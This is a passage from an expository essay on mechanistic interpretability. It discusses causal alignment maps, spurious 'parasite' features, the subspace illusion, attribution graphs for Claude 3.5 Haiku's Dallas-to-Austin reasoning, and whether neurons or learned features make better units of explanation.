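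In their view, a good explanation helps us predict what a system will do in circumstances we haven't observed. We usually see only a small sample of a model's behaviour, few tasks have exact boundaries, and we may also want to know how the model will behave after further training. Suppose a child solves the same-or-different puzzle with shapes and faces, and we think the child does it by comparing each pair and then comparing the results. If the child can already tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we would expect correct answers when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, either we were wrong about the algorithm or it works only for some kinds of object.

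The circuit with D1 and D2 gives us no reason to expect this. No component compares the second pair separately, so the circuit has no such comparison to extend from faces to arrows, and D2 would have to learn the new combinations of shapes and arrows. Two systems can therefore give the same answers on every familiar input and both implement the algorithm under some map, yet we should expect them to behave differently on new inputs. A table of answers would handle new inputs even less well, because it has no entries for them.

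Geiger and colleagues concede too much when they say that, for one exactly defined behaviour in one system at one time, it is hard to ask for more than such a map provides. An explanation should also predict the results of interventions that we can describe without the map. Even on a fixed set of inputs, changing D1 and keeping everything else the same would have no effect, but someone who believed the re-description would expect the answer to change. The map can be used to predict correctly only the results of interventions defined in terms of the map, and some of those change several parts of the system at once.

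They also say that the maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments were strikingly difficult to learn. That is true for the algorithm that stores the first object, but trained maps matched several other algorithms almost perfectly. The fact that some maps are hard to learn gives some protection against false matches, but not enough.

### Predicting when a model will be right

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether knowing a model's algorithm helps predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. They used five tasks, including name prediction, factual recall and multiple-choice questions. For each task, they took an algorithm from earlier research, used DAS with linear maps to locate the algorithm's variables on familiar inputs, and tried to predict which unfamiliar inputs the model would get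 right.

In one task, the model has to determine whether an item's price lies between two limits. The familiar questions give prices in dollars, and an unfamiliar version replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign. Changes of this kind lowered the models' accuracy, although they shouldn't affect a model that simply compares the numbers.

The most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

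1. Run the model on the unfamiliar question and record its answer and the internal value of the algorithm's variable.
2. Insert that value into the model's runs on several familiar questions that it answers correctly.
3. Check how strongly the model now favours the answer it gave to the unfamiliar question.

If the inserted value leads to the same answer in runs on many familiar questions, the model has probably processed the unfamiliar question in the usual way, and the method predicts that its answer is right. If the result depends on which familiar question receives the value, the method predicts a mistake. This also measures what Woodward calls stability, which is whether the link between the variable and the answer holds when background conditions change.

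Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's confidence and with probes that look for signs of a correct answer anywhere in the activations. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. On familiar inputs, the causal methods were about as good as the model's confidence or slightly better. On unfamiliar inputs, counterfactual simulation improved the average score by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods.

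These results support Geiger and colleagues' claim that a useful account of a model's algorithm should help with new inputs. They also suggest that locating variables by intervention is useful in practice, since the probes did worse with similar activations. But the method predicts only whether an answer is right, and a full account of the algorithm should often predict which wrong answer the model will give.

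The study didn't use non-linear maps, so it doesn't show that they would do worse. A direct test would fit linear and non-linear maps to the same model and compare how well the variables they find predict its answers to changed questions. If the non-linear map had higher accuracy on swaps but its variables predicted those answers less well, that would be good reason to think the map had added structure that isn't in the model.

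### Should maps be linear?

Most researchers already use linear maps, sensibly, because the next part of a network usually starts by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives. A single weighted sum can extract a variable that lies along a fixed direction. If extracting the variable requires a large neural network, the rest of the model may be unable to use it.

But some networks store information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks encode each symbol in the direction of the activations and its position in the sequence in the activations' magnitude. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable needed a non-linear map. That may be because such cases are rare, or because most researchers have looked only for linear maps.

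In the third layer of the same-or-different network, the linear map did badly and the non-linear map did well. The network may still use the two comparisons but store them in a more complicated form that the linear map missed. Or it may have already combined them into a final answer, in which case the non-linear map reconstructed variables that no longer have any effect. Both explanations fit the two scores. Without an assumption about how networks store information, there is no principled way to decide how complex a map may be, a problem Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma.

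Even linear maps may have supplied part of the solution in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, because they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. Sun and Toneva's definition of a representation requires linear maps that also never make a set of activations larger, so a map can't turn a barely detectable signal into a strong one.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, restrict which coordinates a map may mix but allow it to be non-linear. In their starting abstraction, each concept has its own block of coordinates. A map may change a block internally in any invertible way and may move coordinates around, but it may not mix blocks. They prove that these are the only maps guaranteed to preserve every abstraction built on those blocks. For instance, replacing one binary variable with the XOR of itself and another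 turns "set the first variable to 0" into "copy the second variable into the first", which is a different kind of intervention.

This rule excludes the misleading re-description of D1 and D2 if we treat them as separate blocks. But it also excludes the harmless re-description of the neurons that store a + b and a − b, unless we put both neurons in one block. We can then no longer swap a without b. If the blocks are groups of neurons, the map can't improve the score, because changing a block internally, swapping the whole block and reversing the change is the same as swapping the neurons. The rule is therefore useful only after some other method has found the right blocks.

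Linear maps are still the better default. They separated the right algorithm from the wrong one in the networks built to test this, and their scores tracked the 410-million-parameter model's progress, while the largest non-linear map scored nearly 100 per cent throughout. A researcher who needs a non-linear map should show that it fails on untrained copies of the model and works on names or objects that weren't used to train the map. Linear maps need checking too, since Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found some that link an output to a property the model records but doesn't use to produce that output.

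## A feature that links gender to verb number: spurious causal variables

The any-algorithm theorem requires alignment maps that can act as lookup tables. Linear maps can't do that, but they can still produce false matches. Sutter, Yao and colleagues show this by imagining a language model that always chooses the right verb, then adding one neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it doesn't change the model's output.

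Suppose someone falsely claims that the model writes *is* after masculine subjects and *are* after feminine ones, so that it would continue "The woman next to the counter" with *are*. A linear map can still combine the new neuron with the direction that controls the verb's number. When we swap the combined variable between sentences, gender seems to control the verb.

### The swap in two dimensions

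Suppose a layer holds just two numbers. The first, g, is the gender neuron. The second, n, controls the verb. The model writes *are* if n is positive and *is* if n is negative. "The man" and "The woman" are both singular, so n is −2 in each case. The state (g, n) is (−1, −2) for "The man" and (1, −2) for "The woman".

The map replaces g and n with the coordinates u = g and w = n − 2g. It is invertible because g = u and n = w + 2u. For "The man", u is −1 and w is 0. To swap in the woman's gender, we set u to 1 and leave w at 0. Converting back gives g = 1 and n = 2, so the model writes *are*.

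The change of n to 2 was a side effect. Because w mixes number with gender, changing u while holding w fixed must also change n. Re-describing the circuit with D1 and D2 supplied a missing link in the same way.

A rotation has less freedom because it must read and write along the same direction. The most it can do here is swap along the diagonal halfway between g and n, which adds 1 to both numbers.

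| What we copy from "The woman" into "The man" | New g | New n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | −1 | −2 | *is* |
| the whole state | 1 | −2 | *is* |
| the diagonal direction (rotation) | 0 | −1 | *is* |
| the coordinate u (linear map) | 1 | 2 | *are* |

If n had started at −0.5 instead of −2, the rotation would have raised it to 0.5, and the model would have written *are*. Rotations can therefore also create the false link, but only when the gender difference is large compared with the distance to the plural side.

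### When a linear map can find a parasite feature

Sutter and colleagues call g a discriminative direction, meaning that all inputs with some property lie above a threshold d along it and all inputs without the property lie below −d. They call n a steering direction, meaning that the model gives one output whenever the activations lie above a threshold t along it and the other output whenever they lie below −t. A parasite feature is a variable that an alignment map creates by using a discriminative direction to push activations along a steering direction, when the two directions are causally independent in the model.

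They prove that an invertible linear map can always do this if the two directions exist, don't lie along the same line, and satisfy

gap / spread > (max + t) / 2d

Here "max" is the largest distance of any input from zero along the steering direction, and "gap" is the smallest distance from any input to a steering threshold. "Spread" is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two inputs in the same group.

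The map multiplies differences in gender and adds the result to number. When the two directions are perpendicular, the multiplier must be larger than the right-hand side, so that a swap between a man and a woman always moves the state past the threshold. It must also be smaller than the left-hand side, so that a swap between two women never does. Suppose d is 1, t is 0.5 and max is 2, so the right-hand side is 1.25. If the gap is 1.5 and the spread is 0.5, the left-hand side is 3, and the multiplier of 2 in the example works. If the spread is 1.5, the left-hand side drops to 1, below the right-hand side, and the theorem no longer guarantees a suitable map.

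Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. A rotation can't scale anything, so d itself must be larger than max + t. The variation within each group, summed over both directions, must also be less than twice the gap.

Like the any-algorithm theorem, these results assume that the model already gives the same answers as the algorithm without intervention. They therefore apply fully to false accounts of how the model does tasks it can do, but only partly to the gender rule.

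### False rules in trained models

A trained model may well have a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects, even though nobody added a neuron to record gender. Sutter and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for the false gender rule in Pythia 1B, with two classes of map. The first contained only rotations. The second allowed a rotation followed by an invertible linear map of the first two coordinates, with the others unchanged. In both cases they swapped a single coordinate of the residual stream at the subject's last token.

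They trained each map on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 others. They scored a swap by the logarithm of the factor by which it raised the odds of the verb form that the false rule predicts. The slightly more expressive maps had strong effects in many layers, and the largest was in layer 4. Rotations had some effect but were less consistent.

The comparison came out differently in two other models. In Qwen2 1.5B, the best layer scored 2.83 with the more expressive maps and 2.03 with rotations, so the swaps multiplied the odds by about 17 and 8. In GPT-2 Medium, the best scores were 2.46 and 2.53, so rotations did slightly better. The more expressive maps include every rotation, so their lower score must be due to how they were trained or how well they carried over to new sentences. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether the rotations in GPT-2 Medium found parasite features. But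 the rule is false by design, and a rotation still multiplied the odds in its favour by about 12, which is a good reason not to trust rotations on their score alone.

Another test used Llama 3.1 8B and sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding. Overall, the sentiment is". The model's answer should depend on the adjectives. Sutter and colleagues trained a map to make it depend on the topic instead, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. Swapping the topic multiplied the odds of the answer predicted by this false rule by about 37. This worked even with nouns and adjectives that were not in the map's training data. Testing on new names showed that the non-linear map had memorised rules for an untrained model, but a similar test would not reveal the false rule here, because topic and sentiment have general directions that also work for new words.

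### Carrying the one

Nobody would seriously propose these rules, but Sutter and colleagues' other main experiment concerns a rule that many people would find plausible. When we add 27 and 64, the ones digits sum to 11, so we write 1 and carry 1 to the tens. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark includes the hypothesis that a model adds this way, with a variable that records whether there is a carry. If we run a model on 27 + 64 and swap in the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, the answer should fall from 91 to 81.

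Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99 per cent of such sums right. Yet when Mueller and colleagues used rotations to look for the carry variable, the model gave the predicted answer after only 54 per cent of swaps on average, and 65 per cent in the best layer. Sutter and colleagues' more expressive maps did far better, especially in layer 20. One possible explanation is that the variable was there all along and rotations were too weak to find it.

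They argue against this with three controls. In the most persuasive one, they kept the carry as the supposed cause but trained maps to make it add or subtract n instead of 10, for every n from 1 to 9. All nine maps succeeded on at least 96.6 per cent of swaps. No method of addition makes a carry worth 7, so a high score for 10 isn't evidence that the model uses the carry in the usual way. It isn't evidence against it either, since the map for 10 could have found a link that was already in the model, even if the other maps created theirs.

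In another control, they moved randomly chosen sums to points all over the map's two-dimensional space and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry formed separate groups, but both groups lay in a region where the answer stayed the same, so moving a sum directly from one group to the other would not have changed its answer. The swap changed the answer only because it copied one coordinate and kept the other, which put the sum in a region where neither group lies. This matches the invented example, where copying both u and w from "The woman" gives n = −2 and the verb *is*. When Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map on real subject–verb agreement in Pythia, singular and plural subjects lay in different output regions, as they should.

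Finally, they deleted the two dimensions from layer 20. Accuracy fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12 per cent on average. The model doesn't depend much on these two dimensions, although the small drop may not be due to chance. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can compensate for missing parts, as GPT-2's backup heads do, so the result is only supporting evidence.

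These controls matter for benchmarks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition to improve on Mueller and colleagues' baselines. The entrants made large gains with non-linear methods in the part about locating causal variables. We can't tell from a ranking by successful swaps whether such a gain comes from finding a variable or building one.

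### The subspace illusion

Researchers had argued about a similar problem three years earlier. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described a small network that copies its input x to its output. Its hidden layer holds three numbers, (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second plus the third. Only the third number carries x to the output. The output doesn't depend on the first, so they call it disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant.

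Suppose we run the network on 1 and swap in values from a run on 5. Swapping the third number changes the output to 5, as expected. Swapping along the diagonal between the first two numbers also gives 5, because the hidden layer becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1. The disconnected first number differs between the two inputs, and the swap writes part of that difference into the dormant second number, which affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the swap creates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

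They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the name-prediction task, where they looked for a direction that records which name comes first. The table shows how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100 per cent removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it. The "ignored part" is the part of a direction that can't affect the next step. For the residual stream, they counted only the three name mover heads as the next step.

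| What they swapped | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| the direction found by training | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| the same direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| the whole set of activations | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the ignored part, and swapping the MLP's whole activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the effect probably depends little on what the MLP learned. They recommend searching in the residual stream, where the direction they found passed all their tests.

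In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) deny that this is an illusion. They point out that the test would also reject the third number in the small network, which everyone accepts as the real signal. The network ignores part of that direction too, because raising the third number by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. If we remove the ignored part and repeat the swap from 5 into 1, the output is only 1.8. Later parts of a network often ignore some of what earlier parts write, so Wu and colleagues don't consider a direction faulty just because later parts ignore some of it.

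They also show that we can rotate the description of the small network so that the suspicious diagonal carries x and passes it to the output. On that description, the network copies its input in two ways. In GPT-2, swapping the MLP direction made the model choose the other name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already defended this result, arguing that one component rarely changes an answer alone and that three components with this effect would be enough to change it.

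Wu and colleagues are right that ignored or inactive directions are not a fault in themselves. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the small network's division into disconnected, dormant and faithful directions is artificial, and that it's hard to define the true explanation of a mechanism. Both accounts of that network correctly give its output as x, but the gender rule wrongly predicts *are* after "The woman".

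Parasite features can also occur without a disconnected or dormant direction. A model may use gender to choose between *he* and *she*, and it uses the number direction in every sentence with a verb. Sutter and colleagues therefore treat the earlier illusion as a special case. They found their parasite features in the residual stream, so following Makelov and colleagues' advice about where to search does not avoid these features.

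### Checks on a learned variable

We could check for internal states that never occur in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often produce such states. Some are harmless and others activate hidden pathways, but they had no general method for telling them apart. A parasite feature could still pass this check. Swapping gender into "The man" may produce a state much like the model's normal state for "The women", and the swapped state would be unusual only because it came from a singular subject.

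Comparing the learned swap with a swap of the whole state is more useful. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, study cases where copying one direction changes the output more than copying the whole state. They prove that if we split a state into perpendicular directions, the effects of copying each one add up approximately to the effect of copying the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the other directions together change the output in the opposite direction. In the two-dimensional example, copying along the diagonal raises n by 1, copying along the perpendicular diagonal lowers it by 1, and copying the whole state leaves it unchanged.

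This happens often. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction to change the model's verdict on a film review. Copying only the component along that direction from the last state before the output had three times the effect of copying the whole state. Most such excesses disappeared when they changed only the training objective, from maximizing the effect to matching the effect the network itself produces. A large effect can therefore result from how researchers trained the direction, and it doesn't show that they have isolated a variable more cleanly.

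This check is enough to reject the gender rule. If copying everything the model represents about "The woman" still produces *is*, her gender can't be what makes the verb plural. The check is less helpful for addition, because copying the whole final state from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 would probably bring over the first sum's digits along with its carry. The answer might then be 29, which wouldn't isolate the effect of the carry. Researchers can instead copy all the dimensions that the map uses, and train control maps for effects that the variable couldn't have.

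### Can we define "causally independent"?

By definition, the two directions in a parasite feature must be causally independent, a term Sutter and colleagues admit they use informally. They offer two conditions and think either should usually be enough. The first is that the directions represent unrelated things in the training data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number, so a competent model should process them separately. The second is that moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect where along the steering direction the model's output changes.

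The condition about training data assumes something about the mechanism we are trying to discover. Models can learn accidental correlations, so we can't infer that a model keeps two things apart just because it ought to. The condition also doesn't help with addition, because the carry and the tens digit are related.

We can test the other condition by changing g, holding n fixed, and checking whether the verb changes or a later layer's number direction moves. This is an ordinary intervention in Woodward's sense. It requires us to identify two directions, but not to know how the rest of the model works. A researcher who trusts the map would hold w fixed instead of n and get the opposite result. We therefore have to choose the directions separately, for example by finding g from the subjects' genders alone and n from its effect on verbs alone.

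The result applies only to the layer, inputs and background conditions that we test. For example, a direction can be independent of the output in one layer because an earlier layer has already used the same information. By layer 20, Llama may have added the carry to the tens digit, and may still store the carry even though no later computation uses it. The carry would then be a real step in the model's addition, even though the feature that Sutter and colleagues found in that layer is a parasite.

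## From Dallas to Austin: heads, neurons or learned features as the unit

Researchers can search a model for a variable they already have in mind, such as a carry or gender. They can also divide the activations into parts first, then work out what each part represents. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach with Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers *Austin*. The researchers asked whether it first identifies the state as Texas or has memorised the answer, and they found evidence of both: a route through Texas and a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. The parts in their explanation depend on choices they made, so we need to know which of those choices affect the result.

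### Learned features

Neurons are the obvious parts to start with, but many seem to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) cites a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons.

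Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore replaced the neurons with learned features. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty

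The error is the squared difference between the real MLP outputs and the reconstructed ones, added up over the layers. The penalty rises with the number of active features and the strength of their contributions, and the researchers choose the penalty's weight, λ. Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent.

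The size of this dictionary affects how narrow its features are. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that was active on all twelve of a set of prompts that Haiku completes with *during*. They found none, and features became less general as the transcoder grew. A large dictionary can have many features for specific cases of a concept but none for the concept itself. A smaller one may contain broader features, but it reproduces the model less accurately. The number of Texas features in Haiku therefore depends on which transcoder is used.

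### Error nodes and two scores

Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested one on an 18-layer research model, using prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. With 10 million features, the replacement chose the same next token as the original half the time.

To study a single prompt, the replacement model is corrected with error nodes, which add back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer and token. The attention patterns, which determine where each head gets its information, are copied from the original run. The corrected model's output then matches the original exactly, but this match is as uninformative as the whole graph's perfect faithfulness. A transcoder with no features would also match, because the error nodes would supply everything.

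They build an attribution graph from the corrected model. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The weight of an edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection. With attention fixed, a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edge weights.

Nobody can interpret an error node, so the researchers measure how much influence passes through them. The replacement score is the share of influence that gets from the prompt to the output entirely through features. The completeness score measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from features or tokens, so it gives partial credit to paths that include error nodes. Suppose a graph is a single chain from the prompt through features A and B to the output, and A, B and the output each get 80 per cent of their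 input from the previous node and the rest from an error node. Completeness is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51.

For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with *telephone*, the graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. When Ameisen and colleagues used a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37.

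Shorter paths probably account for much of this gap. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. If each step loses a fifth of the influence to errors, a 2.3-step path keeps about 60 per cent and a 3.7-step path about 44 per cent.

A shorter path is an improvement only if the model actually takes it. On the other prompt, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for *Denmark*, the separate transcoders found a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features in layer 1. Merging them is helpful if the later layers only amplify the same signal. But the separate transcoders also found Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the merged graph can't show.

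The sparsity penalty may encourage such shortcuts. An early Dallas feature could directly write what the model's Texas neurons write later, which would lower the penalty because no Texas feature would need to be active. Haiku's graph does contain Texas features, so the transcoder didn't remove that step entirely, but part of the direct connection from Dallas to Austin might come from the transcoder and not from Haiku.

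### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98 per cent of what remains. They describe these thresholds as arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the graphs manageable. They report what happens at other thresholds for a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym:

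| Node threshold | Completeness | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.80 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 27 |

Reducing the graph from 137 nodes to 55 makes it much easier to read but leaves more of the computation unexplained, and these figures don't establish which size is correct.

The researchers then group related features by hand into "supernodes". In another acronym prompt, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but the acronym depends only on the word beginning with D. Grouping them means claiming that their differences are irrelevant on this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that handled all the cases they needed.

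In the small diagram that results for the Dallas prompt, *Dallas* features activate *Texas* features, and *capital* features activate *say a capital* features. *Texas* and *say a capital* then contribute to *say Austin*. One of the *Texas* features responds to law and government in Texas, which is narrower than its group's label, but the legal part doesn't matter much for this prompt.

The scores above apply to the larger graphs, not to simplified diagrams like this one. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour a simplified diagram can reproduce, because these diagrams leave out necessary but "boring" features, such as those that indicate a prompt is about mathematics. Leaving them out is a reasonable way to separate background conditions from the interesting steps, but it means the explanation people read has no faithfulness score. The main evidence for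 that explanation comes from interventions.

### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey and colleagues ran their interventions on Haiku itself. Inhibiting the *Dallas* features made the *Texas* features less active but hardly changed the *say a capital* features, and Haiku then named other state capitals. Inhibiting the *capital* features weakened *say a capital* but not *Texas*. When they inhibited *say a capital*, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

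To test the middle step more directly, the researchers changed "Dallas" to "Oakland" and found the features that represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas group and activated the California group. Haiku answered *Sacramento*, as it does when the whole prompt is about Oakland. The false gender rule, by contrast, predicted a verb that the model would never choose for the complete input. The researchers had also labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results.

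One weakness of these experiments is that the interventions were unusually strong. Setting a feature to zero often had too little effect, so the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its original value. When they added features from another prompt, they often made them much more active than usual. Interventions this strong may not meet Craver and colleagues' matching condition. Ameisen and colleagues suspect they were needed because the features capture only part of each mechanism, and the rest continues to favour the original answer. That is plausible, but the experiments are still weaker evidence about how Haiku normally works.

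Some of the confirmed predictions were also guaranteed in advance. Lindsey and colleagues fixed the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, so any direct effect on features before that layer had to match the graph. They often tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They therefore put most weight on changes in the model's final output, which the method doesn't guarantee.

In a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn on 20 prompts. The graph's estimates of influence between features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. When they made the same change in the original model and in the corrected replacement, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over many layers. We should therefore be more confident about a link between nearby layers than about a chain across many layers.

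### Is "Texas" the right variable?

Whether "Texas" is proportional to the answer, with neither too much detail nor too little, depends on its alternatives. Imagine a model that names the right capital for eight cities, two in each of four states, and sees each city equally often. We can score three possible causes with Gebharter and Eronen's measures:

| Cause variable | Entropy of cause | Mutual information | Joint entropy | PROP | Specificity |
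|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| city | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 1 |
| state | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Texas / not Texas | 0.81 | 0.81 | 2 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The best variable is the state, with one value per state. Inhibiting the Texas features tests only the on/off variable in the last row, which doesn't predict what capital will replace Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California features tests the variable with several values, so it is more informative.

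The swap shows that changing the state changes the answer. Proportionality also requires that differences within a state don't matter. To test this, a researcher could run the model on a prompt about Houston and copy the values of the Texas features into the Dallas run. The answer should stay the same, and its probability should barely change.

The direct connection from Dallas to Austin complicates this, because if it has much effect, the city still matters once we fix the state. To measure that effect, we could change "Dallas" to "Oakland" while holding the Texas features at their original values, and see how much less likely *Austin* becomes. As with verb agreement, whether a small change matters depends on how finely we define the effect.

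We know less about how stable the features are across prompts. The California features came from a different prompt and still worked in the Dallas one, but the two prompts differ by only one word. Lindsey and colleagues also tried places that aren't U.S. states, and some of these needed stronger injections. An attribution graph describes only one prompt, because it uses that prompt's attention patterns and error nodes. Another prompt about Texas may activate different features, and a researcher would have to group them again.

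A stricter test would fix the Texas and California groups in advance and use them on a new question, such as the largest city in the state containing Dallas. Swapping the groups should change the answer from *Houston* to *Los Angeles*. If the swap changed only answers about capitals, "Texas" would be a misleading label for a variable that means "the capital is Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues chose the Dallas prompt as an example of their method's success. They say their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so we can't assume that the model's other answers divide into steps as neatly.

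### Heads, layers and sparse feature circuits

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2026), a survey in *Computational Linguistics*, compares the units that researchers use to explain networks. It calls them mediators because causes act through them. The survey recommends choosing a unit that suits the study's purpose, and weighing how easy the unit is to interpret against the computing needed to find it.

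Heads and whole layers do very well by the second standard, because they are already part of the model and there are few enough to test one at a time. But Ameisen and colleagues point out that components this large have many unrelated roles across different texts. If we learned that layer 12 matters for the Dallas prompt, we still wouldn't know whether it identifies the state, retrieves the capital or handles the grammar.

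Heads are nevertheless the better unit for explaining why a model attends to a particular word. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The attribution graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier. An account in terms of heads explains that one of them attends to "Sally" because it followed the earlier "Aunt". Feature graphs miss this step because they copy the model's attention patterns without explaining them. They would also miss much of GPT-2's name-prediction circuit, since some of its heads work by changing where other heads attend.

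Learned features are easier to interpret than whole layers but take more compute to find. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for a 2-billion-parameter model would take about 210 hours on an H100 GPU. For 5 million features and a 9-billion-parameter model, they estimate 3,844 hours.

The earlier *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct activations instead of predicting an MLP's output from its input. Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream. They estimated each feature's average effect over many pairs of sentences, kept the features whose effect exceeded a threshold, and included the autoencoders' errors as nodes. The resulting circuit describes a task rather than a single prompt, so it is a better test of whether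 a mechanism is stable across inputs.

On verb agreement in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, about 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. Marks and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify people's professions from short biographies, using data in which profession and gender always went together. When a person inspected the features and removed those that seemed to be about gender, the classifier relied on gender much less. For this purpose, it matters more that a person can recognise what a unit represents than that the unit is easy to find.

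### The case for neurons

Arora and colleagues dispute the idea that circuits made of neurons must be far larger than circuits made of learned features. They found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and they found small neuron circuits for Marks and colleagues' agreement task. When they repeated the Dallas experiment with neurons, small sets of neurons represented steps such as finding a city's state, and changing those neurons changed the model's answer.

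Using neurons as the unit doesn't require training another network, and it leaves no reconstruction error, because together the neurons produce the MLP's exact output. But Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features did much better than neurons on all their measures, including ratings of interpretability. In that comparison they set weakly active neurons to zero, so the neurons no longer reproduced the MLPs' output exactly.

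In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further, arguing that researchers had been wrong to give up on neurons. Cammarata had helped find the circuit that introduced superposition to much of the field, in which an image model appeared to spread information about cars across neurons for dogs. Cammarata now thinks this was a misreading, because no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons.

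Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata also retrained the image model InceptionV1 with an improved architecture, after which at least 99 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

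According to Cammarata, most neurons that still look polysemantic started out detecting one thing and expanded from there. One detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This could count as one job or three. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how we count such cases and on whether we include weak activations, such as a Donald Trump neuron's response to MAGA hats. The 90 per cent figure therefore depends partly on the neurons and partly on how broadly we define a "job".

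In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) suggest that a better way to decide is to look at what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron adds *John* to the model's prediction in both cases, so the difference between them is irrelevant to that effect.

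In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. A neuron could still contribute one concept on one occasion and an unrelated concept on another, so this doesn't mean that 99 per cent of neurons contribute only one concept. They also found that a neuron's output has roughly the same meaning in most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

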